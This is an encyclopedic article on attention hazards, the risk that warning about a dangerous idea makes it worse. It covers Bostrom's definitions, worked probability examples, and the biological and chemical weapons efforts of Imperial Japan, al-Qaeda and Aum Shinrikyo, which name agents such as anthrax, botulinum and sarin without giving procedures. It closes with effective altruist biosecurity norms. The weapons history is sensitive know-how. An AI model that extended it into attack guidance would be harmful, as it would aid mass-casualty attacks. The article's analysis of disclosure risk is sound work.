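# Attention hazards: how warning of a danger can make it worse

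## What an attention hazard is and how it works

An attention hazard is the risk that someone creates by drawing attention to an especially effective way of doing harm. The risk can exist even if the idea is already public and the person who raises it gives no method and intends only to warn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011, and people who work on biological weapons, catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence have since used it when deciding what to discuss openly. A government that announces its fear of a particular weapon may get better defences, but it may also show its enemies which weapon to pursue.

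### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines a broad category. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves aside false information, though it also does damage. Because the term refers to a risk, a paper on a dangerous-looking technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a guide to the term.

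Bostrom then sorts these hazards by the form in which the information is passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even "without a data-rich detailed specification". The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from the "mere drawing of attention" to an especially potent or relevant idea or piece of data, even if it is already "known". A fact can be in a journal for years without any attacker noticing it or thinking it worth a second look.

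In this scheme, merely demonstrating that something can be done is an idea hazard. A nuclear explosion, for example, shows onlookers that a nuclear bomb is possible, and that knowledge alone makes imitation more likely. The onlookers learn something new, whereas an attention hazard arises when somebody brings up information that is already known.

Bostrom also lists a "signaling hazard", which comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. His example is the serious academic who avoids a subject popular with crackpots for fear that working on it would look flaky. This can be confused with an attention hazard because he also writes that public worry about viral attacks "may signal to an adversary" that viral weapons are promising, but that signal is about the weapon rather than the people who are worried.

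Later writers have often merged idea hazard and attention hazard. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper about AI-generated audio, images, video and text, has no separate entry for idea hazards. Its example of an attention hazard is "the idea that it is possible to use voice-cloning for phishing" (fraud by impersonation). That would be an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense to a criminal who had never thought of it. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a guide to biological information hazards written for the effective altruism movement's online forum, define attention hazard as "Risk of Increased Attention" and treat it as largely implied by their categories for bad or careless actors who acquire new ideas or details. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI systems on dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers, describes attention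 hazards as typically created by well-meaning people who raise awareness of hazardous information, and does not require that the information already be known.

The difference matters because it changes what silence can achieve. Silence may keep a new idea from attackers altogether, but it can only leave a published idea as hard to find as it already was. The harm done by warning about a published idea is therefore how much the warning raises the chance that attackers find it.

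### How a warning shortens the search

Bostrom argues that that gap can be large because there are countless ways of doing harm, and finding the best one is an enormous task. Anyone who points to a few especially potent ones has done part of the search for the attacker. If a country concentrates its public discussion on defence against viruses, an adversary can infer that viruses deserve more study than conventional explosives or chemicals. The inference gets more useful as the defenders get better at their job, because a careful public analysis of a country's worst vulnerabilities is also a guide to attacking it.

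Attention hazards also arise in areas unrelated to weapons. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on the ethics of studying sensitive information that people have exposed in public documents, points out that research outputs and analysis tools can make such information much easier for third parties to find. It cites one team that withheld its analysis code for this reason. The documents were already public, but the code would have spared others the work of finding the ones containing sensitive information.

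A warning can also help someone argue for using a dangerous technology. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that a scammer who sees the value of voice cloning may still have to persuade a superior that it justifies the cost, and that a compelling case from an authoritative third party makes this easier. An expert's public warning could provide that case.

Suppose there are 100 avenues of attack, of which 2 are potent and 98 would achieve nothing, and an attacker has the resources to try 5. If the attacker picks at random, the chance of missing both potent avenues is (95 × 94) / (100 × 99), or about 90%, so the chance of hitting at least one is about 10%. If a public warning narrows the list to 10 avenues, including both potent ones, the chance of missing both falls to (5 × 4) / (10 × 9), or about 22%, and the chance of hitting at least one rises to about 78%.

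The warning has made the danger about eight times as great. People usually issue warnings to get defences built, and those defences are a benefit of the warning. To bring the risk back to where it started, they must stop about 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed after the warning. Stopping half of them would look like an achievement by most standards, but the chance of a successful attack would still be 39%, four times the original figure.

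The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether the warning is right. If only one of the two potent avenues is on the list of 10, the chance is 50%. If neither is on the list and the attacker tries only listed avenues, the chance is zero, so a mistaken warning can protect people unintentionally.

These figures depend on some generous simplifications:

- The attacker chooses blindly before the warning and believes it completely afterwards.
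- All avenues cost the same to try, and the attacker tries five different ones with or without the warning.
- A potent avenue always works unless a defence prompted by the warning stops it.

Real attackers violate all of these assumptions. One with some expertise would have done better than 10% without the warning, so the warning adds less risk. The warning can also inspire someone who had no plans to attack, which adds risk that the example leaves out. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat awareness of a method as the first stage, followed by deployment, which takes skills and resources, and sustained use, which happens only if the method is worth the effort. Narrowing the list of methods therefore does little to help someone who can't carry out any of them.

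Their voice-cloning case also shows why it is hard to judge a warning without counting how it helps defenders. Careful researchers might avoid telling reporters how criminals could use cloned voices. But public concern may be needed to get telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, which would protect people from criminals who thought of the trick themselves.

Bostrom catalogues the ways in which information can do harm, but he gives no figures and expressly leaves open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. He is mildly optimistic about the overall balance. "One likes to believe", he writes, that investigating existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) and most other risks will tend to reduce them. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information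 hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. The search argument shows that a warning can backfire, but finding out how often this happens requires evidence about actual attackers.

### Which attackers learn something

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the risk of publicizing a danger depends on who the likely attackers are and what they could discover for themselves. If defenders expect a few highly sophisticated attackers, they can share an easily discovered danger widely, because the attackers probably know it already or soon will, and the people working on protection benefit. If defenders expect large numbers of unsophisticated attackers, publicity becomes risky even for insights that an expert would find obvious, because many of those attackers would never have discovered them alone.

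Lewis and colleagues never use the phrase "attention hazard", although they cite Japan's and al-Qaeda's biological weapons programmes as cases in which an enemy's concern prompted the effort. Their condition still fits the search argument closely. If the invented attacker above could try 50 avenues instead of 5, the chance of finding a potent one without any help would already be about 75%. The warning would make success certain, since the attacker could now try everything on the list. But defences would need to stop only about a quarter of the resulting attacks for the warning to reduce the overall risk, so a warning that was reckless against the weaker attacker is fairly easy to justify here.

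However, attackers who lack good ideas also tend to lack the skills and resources to carry them out. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a large state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas a single individual could exploit a flaw in banking software. An amateur who learns that a weapon is promising but has no hope of making it gains nothing. Publicity is most worrying when a method is hard to think of but easy to carry out, and many people would use it. It matters much less when the method is hard to carry out, at least until technology makes it easier.

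### Repetition and the horsepox coverage

A single warning may go unnoticed, but Bostrom argues that each new discussion of an idea can make it more salient. He therefore calls it a mistake to assume that an idea can do no further harm once it is public, and he suggests the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one indicator of how much more effect it could have.

The press coverage of horsepox is an example. In 2017 it became widely known that researchers at the University of Alberta had assembled the horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Many news agencies expressed shock, but specialists were calmer. *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quoted Paul Duprex of Boston University as saying, "This shouldn't surprise anyone."

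The biologist Kevin Esvelt saw this gap between specialists and everyone else as the problem. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) accepted that the capability was hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology, since scientists had already assembled far larger genomes. But few people would have connected a synthetic yeast chromosome with a deadly virus, and the news articles made the connection for them in detail. For those readers this was a new idea, which is presumably why the two categories are so hard to separate in practice. He applied the same reasoning to citations. Citing a hazard that is already public seems nearly harmless, but each citation makes the dangerous details a little easier to find, and he left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject.

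The virologist Thiel (2018), however, judged in *Synthetic viruses* that the horsepox publication made no major difference to the likelihood of somebody recreating smallpox. He and Esvelt could both be right, because Thiel was judging the scientific paper and Esvelt was complaining largely about the headlines. Esvelt names no attacker who took the idea from a newspaper, so the episode illustrates the mechanism more than it measures it. The dispute itself publicized the subject again, as *PLOS Pathogens* published both men's articles on the same day, along with a reply from the two scientists who had done the experiments, Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*.

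### Suppression that backfires

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to stop people talking about a danger often backfire. An adversary who discovers that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and invest more in understanding it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

This is popularly called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over the publication of a photograph of her house. Without the lawsuit, few people would have known the photograph existed, according to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015). *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why suppression spreads information: conflict is interesting, censorship makes people angry,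 and an effort to hide something is evidence that it is worth having. That evidence is enough to interest an attacker, even without the conflict or anger.

There is now decent evidence of the effect, though it comes from library borrowing. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compared the circulation of the 25 most-banned titles in US libraries with that of similar books that no library had banned. After a ban, circulation of the banned titles rose by 12% relative to the others, and by 11.2% even in states without bans. Lesser-known authors accounted for the whole increase. If anything similar holds for dangerous ideas, public attempts to suppress them would increase attention most for the obscure ones. But these were high-profile local bans on books that people could still get elsewhere, so the result has little bearing on a secret that nobody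 outside a laboratory has seen.

The famous cases also give a misleading impression of how often suppression fails. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* suggests that backlashes big enough to reach the national news are probably very rare, and that most people who receive a legal demand for silence quietly comply. Successful suppression goes unreported, so nobody can count it properly. The paper treats small, local backlashes as the greater concern. When a diving company in the Maldives sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe, the general public never heard about it, but scuba divers, who were the company's customers, did. A dangerous idea also has a narrow audience of this kind, so it can do damage without becoming famous.

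Lewis and colleagues argue that trying to make information secret at a late stage can be counterproductive, because a public dispute over whether scientists should have released it publicises the information. Attackers can also learn from the dispute which approaches experts consider especially dangerous, and it rewards researchers who want notoriety or citations. One of their case studies followed roughly this course. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta how his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious among mammals. A US advisory board recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one only after his talk, and the argument that followed drew in two governments and the World Health Organization. Lewis and colleagues would prefer researchers to assess such hazards before an experiment begins, when there is no result yet to suppress.

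## Weapons programmes said to have followed an enemy's warnings: Japan, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo

Most of the evidence about real attackers comes from three biological weapons programmes. Imperial Japan and al-Qaeda are the usual examples of attackers who took an idea from an enemy's fears. The third programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader, by contrast, apparently came to suspect that the enemy's fears were a trick.

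### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

On 17 June 1925, delegates at a Geneva conference on the arms trade signed a protocol banning the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Japan later carried out the most extensive biological attacks up to 1945. Almost all the known victims were Chinese, and most were civilians.

Lewis and colleagues write in a single sentence that the Western powers, by publicly renouncing biological weapons, let Japan know that they thought such weapons useful, and that this inspired Japan to develop and use its own. They cite *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017), an overview that draws mainly on other historians' work, so the evidence has to come from earlier sources.

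The story centres on Shiro Ishii, who led Japan's biological warfare unit, Unit 731. According to *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, an account by the advocacy group Pacific Atrocities Education, Ishii reasoned that a weapon the entire world was willing to outlaw could benefit a Japan bent on expansion. Motive is the hardest part of such a story to check, and this one is neat enough that people would probably repeat it even if it had been a minor consideration.

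Ishii also argued that bacteria would be cheaper to produce than conventional weapons, which was true with or without the Geneva Protocol. In 1928 he travelled widely abroad and collected research on biological warfare from several countries. German agents had already used germs for sabotage in the First World War. Given his interests, Ishii would very likely have found the idea without the Protocol. The ban may have helped him more in getting the approval he needed from his superiors in the army and navy, because he could point out that the great powers took these weapons seriously.

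The text of the Protocol made this worse. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) notes that it belonged to the laws of war and did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. It therefore drew attention to biological weapons while leaving governments free to build them. The Protocol might easily have left biological weapons out. Poland insisted on adding them, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), and if the other delegations had refused, Ishii would have had to make his case without citing the ban.

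But Zanders also credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for the complete bans on chemical and biological weapons that followed decades later. So the delegates may have been right to sign it even if the story about Ishii's reasoning is true.

### Al-Qaeda and Zawahiri's message

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better, because it includes a private message from one of the group's leaders. In the autumn of 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that thieves had taken from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell (ArtsJournal, 2004). The desktop, which Osama bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri had used more than anyone else, held nearly a thousand text documents. Cullison published the message in "Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive" (*The Atlantic*, September 2004), and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's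 Anthrax Program* quotes it at length from that article.

Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, on 15 April 1999 to pass on what he had learned from a book about these weapons. Despite their extreme danger, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this by saying again and again how worrying it was that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, that victims might not notice a germ attack for days and that defence was very difficult. He wanted Atef to look for a specialist, and somebody to obtain more books and articles. The two men started a programme the following month.

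Zawahiri's message is very strong evidence for an attention hazard, because he was writing privately to a colleague, had no obvious reason to flatter or taunt the Americans, and credited them with the idea. But the message is less precise than people tend to make it. Zawahiri doesn't say which warnings he meant, and "these weapons" may include chemical as well as biological ones, since his reading list covered both. Al-Qaeda was also already interested in weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden had called acquiring them a "religious duty" in 1998, and the structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for them. Zawahiri's remark is therefore most believable if it applies to biological weapons in particular.

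The usual candidate for the warning is a television appearance by the US defence secretary, William Cohen, on 16 November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of the scene was allegedly found later in Afghanistan. But Cohen was showing how many people anthrax could kill, while Zawahiri had been struck by the claim that such weapons were easy to make. Other American statements fit that better. In 1997 a Pentagon advisory board reported that chemical and biological agents were relatively easy to obtain and needed no large or expensive facilities. Richard Danzig, a Navy secretary under President Clinton, wrote in the late 1990s that biological weapons were "so potent and so cheap". Since Zawahiri complained of *repeated* expressions of concern, it is probably a mistake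 to look for one decisive broadcast.

A rival explanation comes from George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time and later wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo.

However al-Qaeda got the idea, it did very little with it. The programme, code-named "Yogurt", had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes from the same files Zawahiri's query about a subordinate's mobile phone bill of $756, more than a third of the lower figure. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, searched Europe for a strain of anthrax that could cause disease and for vaccines to protect the staff. He obtained neither and complained about the money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree. He worked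 in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in late 2001.

A US government commission concluded in 2005 that this work had gone further than intelligence agencies had realised. Some of the material behind that conclusion is still secret, and the claim that al-Qaeda obtained a dangerous strain is disputed. Nobody has shown that the group produced a usable weapon.

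Al-Qaeda would probably have pursued biological weapons eventually, even without the American warnings. Its leaders wanted weapons that could kill on a very large scale, the Tokyo attack had been reported worldwide, and Zawahiri was a doctor who could use the medical literature. The warnings may have brought the decision forward by a few years, or raised the priority of biological weapons among options al-Qaeda was already considering. They could not provide a strain or a competent microbiologist willing to do the laboratory work.

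### Leitenberg's case against official alarm

The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg draws a much harsher conclusion from the same message in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009). He notes that bioterrorism had killed no US citizens in the twentieth century and five in the twenty-first by the time he wrote, while hospital infections killed about 99,000 Americans a year. No international terrorist group had mastered even elementary microbiology. Yet American officials and advocates had spent two decades describing a devastating attack as easy and more or less inevitable.

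He argued that this talk "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's attempt, and that if terrorists did succeed with a biological weapon in the coming decades, much of the blame would belong to the people who kept explaining to them how useful one would be. He expected those people to continue, because Congress and the White House had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since 2001 and many organisations now depended on the money. In his own writing, he withheld the citation of a paper that he thought could help someone turn anthrax into a weapon.

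Zawahiri's sentence supports a weaker claim than "specifically provoked". The dates also cast doubt on the stronger claim. Leitenberg himself dates al-Qaeda's effort from 1997, and Cohen did not hold up his bag of sugar until mid-November that year. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, al-Qaeda members stepped up their chemical and biological work after the group moved to Afghanistan in 1996. If work on germs was already under way, later warnings could have encouraged it but not started it.

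The two halves of Leitenberg's case are also in some tension, since getting people interested in microbiology does little harm if they are hopeless at it. He would have to answer that some future group will be better at it, and the interest has lasted. In February 2009 a Kuwaiti professor on al-Jazeera promoted an attack on the United States with four pounds of anthrax, which he guaranteed would kill 330,000 people within an hour. His claim resembles Cohen's about a five-pound bag, though that may be a coincidence.

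His opponents thought the danger was real whatever anyone said about it. Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in July 2008 that terrorists had sought biological agents and that the capability was within their reach. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center gives a better reason for doubting that Washington's rhetoric mattered much. Al-Qaeda's leaders had no interest in small attacks with crude poisons, and Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". On this reading, the leaders' ambitions for the war with America drove the search for terrible weapons. That is compatible with Zawahiri's message, since people who have already decided on an enormous attack still have to choose a method, and a warning can influence that choice.

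In 2008 the FBI named a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence institute as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed the five Americans in Leitenberg's count. The letters therefore support the alarm less than they might seem to. Leitenberg thought the FBI's finding changed the whole question of who was capable of such an attack. It was also awkward for the government, which had responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence.

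Much of what Leitenberg objects to was false, including the claim that these weapons were simple to make, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. His complaint is easier to act on than one about accurate warnings, because officials could have stopped saying that anybody can make these weapons and still explained why vaccines and disease surveillance were worth having, though they might have got less money for them.

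### Aum Shinrikyo and the wrong weapon

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic cult led by a guru, Shoko Asahara, with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. In March that year it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, killing 13 people. It had already attacked the city several times with biological weapons, but those attacks failed so completely that the authorities never realised they had happened. Most of what is known from inside the cult comes from interviews with former members, some on death row, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Danzig, the lead author, had previously called biological weapons potent and cheap.

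The cult chose its first biological weapon almost casually. In 1989 Asahara decided to have a troublesome lawyer killed and asked his disciples what the most potent poison was. Hideo Murai, a physicist by training, said botulinum. The disciples murdered the lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son by other means, but Asahara remembered the answer. After the cult's candidates lost badly in the February 1990 election, he ordered his followers to acquire botulinum.

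This account includes no American warning. Asahara's mistake was to ask for the deadliest poison in the world, which is of little use to people who can't make or spread it. Cult members brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of yellow liquid, most of it growth medium. The estimate rests on one participant's memory of about 50 batches. They sprayed the liquid from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, including a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but used a harmless vaccine strain, and again no one became sick.

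How the cult chose sarin is more relevant to attention hazards. The Japanese text of the study's second edition, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), includes the recollections of the cult's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya. He said that Murai returned from Russia in June 1993, told him that enemies might attack the cult with chemical weapons, and asked him to learn how to identify them. Tsuchiya went to a university library to work out what an enemy would use and reported that sarin would be the most cost-effective. Murai then had him make some, supposedly so that the cult could practise detecting it. Tsuchiya had good reason to make his own part sound innocent. If his account is true, though, the cult chose the weapon for its attack from a threat assessment he wrote to help defend it.

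By August 1993 Asahara had come to favour chemical weapons. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the biological failures also led Asahara to decide that the Americans had been hyping bioterrorism to mislead groups like his into unproductive work, and away from weapons that might be more effective. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, suspects that Washington was not so crafty, "at least not intentionally so".

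This story is appealing, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on one interview, which Danzig conducted on 21 April 2008 with Fumihiro Joyu, a former senior Aum member, about 15 years after the events. The Japanese edition also gives nearly the opposite meaning, saying that Asahara thought the American comments were intended to keep would-be terrorists from pursuing biological weapons. Bleek's version makes better sense, because the remark comes straight after a passage on how failure convinced the group that the work was harder than it had believed. The Japanese edition is a translation from English, and a translation error would explain the difference.

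It is also unclear which American comments Asahara could have had in mind. Leitenberg traces the alarm to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, argued that progress in microbiology and the spread of the technology had increased the threat. By 1989 American officials were saying that the number of countries with offensive programmes had risen from four to ten since 1972. In a 1995 statement, reposted on a blog as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (Sopko and Edelman, 2013), two Senate staff members also referred to their subcommittee's work in 1989. But the official estimates were about governments. The slogan that bioterrorism was "not a matter of whether; just when" dates from the years after 1995, when Asahara was in custody. He may have been thinking of the warnings about states, or the later talk of bioterrorism may have influenced Joyu's memory by 2008.

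So exaggerated alarm can misdirect an attacker in principle, just as a wrong list of promising weapons would in the search argument, but Aum is poor evidence that this has happened. The cult does show that pursuing the wrong weapon can delay an attacker by years. It also shows how little anyone should rely on such a delay, which protects people only until the attacker gives up on that weapon. Aum put years of work into germs, though some of the delay had nothing to do with biology, since the cult had begun building a chemical weapons plant in 1990 and dismantled it when police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. Once it turned to sarin, it learned quickly. Its leaders planned to make 70 tonnes, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, later said that mass production had been only a few years away. Danzig and colleagues regard the long run of failures as a warning about what persistent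 terrorists can eventually achieve.

### A possible chain from Tokyo to Kandahar

Tenet's explanation of al-Qaeda's interest and Zawahiri's own may describe the same chain of events, in which Aum's attack alarmed the Americans, they said so in public for several years, and al-Qaeda heard them. This is an inference from the dates, and the first step is the best supported. Within months of the attack, a Senate subcommittee held hearings that used Aum as a case study, where Sopko and Edelman told senators that weapons of mass destruction might be the most serious threat to national security. Cohen's broadcast came two years later, and Zawahiri's message about 17 months after that. But there is no evidence that Cohen and the other officials would have kept quiet about germs if Aum had never existed. The alarm had begun in the 1980s, and al-Qaeda could equally have read about the Tokyo attack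 in a newspaper.

If the chain is real, it left out the most useful fact, which was that Aum had found germs too difficult but had got nerve gas to work. Public discussion after 1995 presented biological weapons as simple to make, and al-Qaeda, like Aum, got stuck looking for a strain of anthrax that could kill. Bleek points out that Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical attacks because those had caused casualties, and that apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig did.

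An accurate report of Aum's experience in 1996 might have persuaded Zawahiri not to bother with anthrax, but it might also have persuaded him to spend his few thousand dollars on sarin. Danzig and colleagues faced a similar problem when they finally published. They printed their main finding, that terrorists can acquire chemical weapons more easily than biological ones, but left out the appendix on the cult's sarin production, which they offered to suitable readers on request.

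## Rules for discussing biological threats among effective altruists

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) explain why newcomers to biosecurity should watch what they say, and their first example of harm is Zawahiri's message. The May 2024 version is for people taking an introductory course on pandemics run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Chris Bakerlee worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the effective altruism movement's work in this area. He and Tessa Alexanian say that the document is not official policy and that some experienced colleagues would reasonably disagree with parts of it.

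The rules discourage brainstorming new ways of causing harm with biology. Discussions should use well-known historical examples where possible, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons programme. A group that needs a worse example may imagine a respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate and the contagiousness of measles, as long as nobody speculates about the biology behind it. The rules favour work on defences against many threats, including cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly, because people can work on these without a detailed picture of any particular attack.

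Anyone planning to publish a blog post or organise an event on biological threats should consult more experienced people first. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that if 24 people think of a dangerous idea and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still release it, and this can't be undone. Even if all 25 were quite cautious and each had only a 4% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of them would is about 64%.

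They discourage brainstorming even in small, trusted groups, since it is hard to know who is trustworthy. One of their examples is Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI named as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. They also worry about the absurd outcome of well-meaning discussion groups producing most of the world's new ideas for biological catastrophes.

### Well-known facts and obscure ones

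The guidance treats well-known facts as generally safe to discuss, but it urges caution about public facts that are relatively obscure, because discussing them draws more attention to them. Bakerlee and Alexanian call this an "attention hazard", using the term in Bostrom's sense. Their list of safe topics, meant to let newcomers relax a little, includes the free availability of the smallpox genome online, the horsepox paper and the fact that some companies selling synthetic DNA do not screen their orders properly. A list of the companies that fail to screen would be hazardous even if every item were public somewhere, because it would save an attacker the trouble of finding them.

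This is a sensible line, but what counts as safe changes over time. Esvelt objected to press coverage of horsepox in 2018, and six years later horsepox was on the safe list because of that same attention. Newcomers also can't easily judge how well known a fact is among potential attackers, as opposed to biologists, so in practice people probably rely more on the list than on the principle.

### What an early disclosure costs

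To put a number on the harm, Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone keeps quiet, somebody rediscovers the design and it becomes widely known in year 10, which leaves the world exposed for 20 years. If somebody publicises it today, the world is exposed for 30 years, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution grows from 5% to 7.5% of the original total.

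Bakerlee and Alexanian describe this as adding 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk of a global catastrophe, where each point is a hundredth of the baseline risk. If the total risk were 4%, the design would account for 0.2 percentage points of it. Disclosure would raise that to 0.3, and the total to 4.1%. A reader could easily add 2.5 to 4 instead, get 6.5%, and overstate the increase 25 times. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of a global catastrophe is still a great deal of harm for one blog post to do.

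The result depends heavily on how long the secret would have lasted. If the design still represents 5% of the risk but would have become widely known in two years anyway, disclosing it today adds less than 0.4 points of baseline risk. If it would have stayed obscure until year 25, disclosing it today makes the exposure six times as long and adds 25 points. People are bad at guessing which situation they are in. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that someone else will probably "say it anyway", but they point out that this might not happen for a very long time. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, even though the idea seemed obvious to others once they heard it.

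The example also leaves out any defences that people build because of the early warning. Defences that removed a third of the design's risk would cancel the increase. If a complete defence took 12 years to build once the design became public, the world would be exposed for 12 years whether the publicity came today or in year 10. If only the people who could build the defence were told today, and they kept the secret, they would finish in year 12, two years after the design became widely known, so the world would be exposed for only those two years.

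Bakerlee and Alexanian expect little from such defences because, they argue, weaknesses in biological systems are often far harder to patch than flaws in software, and the best response to a specific threat may be the broad defences that people should be building anyway. They also accept that it is sometimes right to quietly tell a few people who could develop countermeasures, but a reading group seldom includes such people.

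### "Info hazard!" as a way of ending a conversation

For years before the 2024 guidance, people inside the movement had complained that caution had gone too far. Crawford and colleagues wrote in their guide *Bioinfohazards* (2019) that calling out "Info hazard!" "shuts down discussion by fiat", since the reasons for it may also be information hazards. They had seen this happen even when the information was already available. The 2024 guidance allows something similar, suggesting that a worried participant might change the subject without saying why, for fear of the Streisand effect.

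Their guide also lists the harms of secrecy. One is that talented people stay away from a field that looks empty. It gives the example of an invented biology graduate who sees little discussion of the worst biological risks, concludes that effective altruists don't take them seriously and goes to work on something else. Another harm is that nobody stops dangerous work. In the early 1970s, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory told other students about a plan to use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Word reached a scientist who warned Berg that the virus caused tumours in small animals. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the dangers until then. A rule against idle talk about hazardous experiments might have prevented that conversation.

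Gregory Lewis, lead author on *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, agreed in the comments with most of the guide's advice on what is risky, but he disputed its account of why people keep quiet. He wrote that the main motive for discretion is often, perhaps usually, unrelated to information hazards. Biosecurity is a mature and politically very sensitive field with powerful interests, and even a harmless subject such as better oversight of risky research can be delicate to raise in public. A clumsy newcomer could discredit a good idea or alienate the officials whose support it needs. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, and he considered himself below average in experience at most expert meetings he attended.

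Spiracular, a pseudonymous contributor to the guide, accepted much of this but described several conversations about disease at effective altruist gatherings that had ended early or turned into long discussions of information hazards. Many people there seemed to understand the concept of an information hazard better than any biology.

Lewis's explanation is convincing for professionals who deal with governments. It is a weaker defence of the people Spiracular had met, who gave information hazards as their reason. If their real worry is political, they could say so, since they can safely explain that a subject is sensitive for a health ministry. When they call it an information hazard instead, nobody can question what is an ordinary judgement about tact.

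### Threat models that outsiders cannot see

A more serious complaint is that secrecy keeps people from judging how large the danger is. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a culture in which junior people defer to senior ones without learning their reasons. Its author, whose research Open Philanthropy funded, wrote that the funder's staff effectively controlled entry to the field, were unusually cautious and had little time to explain themselves. The post quotes a researcher who said that newcomers fixate on a "gospel" of approved projects, and who had been asked too many times whether they would work on protective equipment or germicidal ultraviolet light.

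A calculation in the post shows why this matters for policy. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, even at a low price of $500 each. They last only about five years, so that comes to $8 billion a year before storage. A government would want to know what kind of pandemic could justify the expense and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough, but the rules keep an advocate from answering.

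A commenter replied that advocates should use the least hazardous argument they can. Natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic equipment, and laboratory accidents can justify developing better respirators, so few policies require discussing engineered weapons. This approach would often work, but if deliberate attacks are an advocate's real reason, it also invites the suspicion the post complained about, that effective altruists ask for policies without fully disclosing why.

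Another commenter, who organised a local group, said that members with backgrounds in biology and engineering were dismissing biological risk because nobody could show them threat models (accounts of how a catastrophe would happen). One reply conceded that a public resource would be hard to produce, because a scenario detailed enough to persuade sceptics might well do more harm than good.

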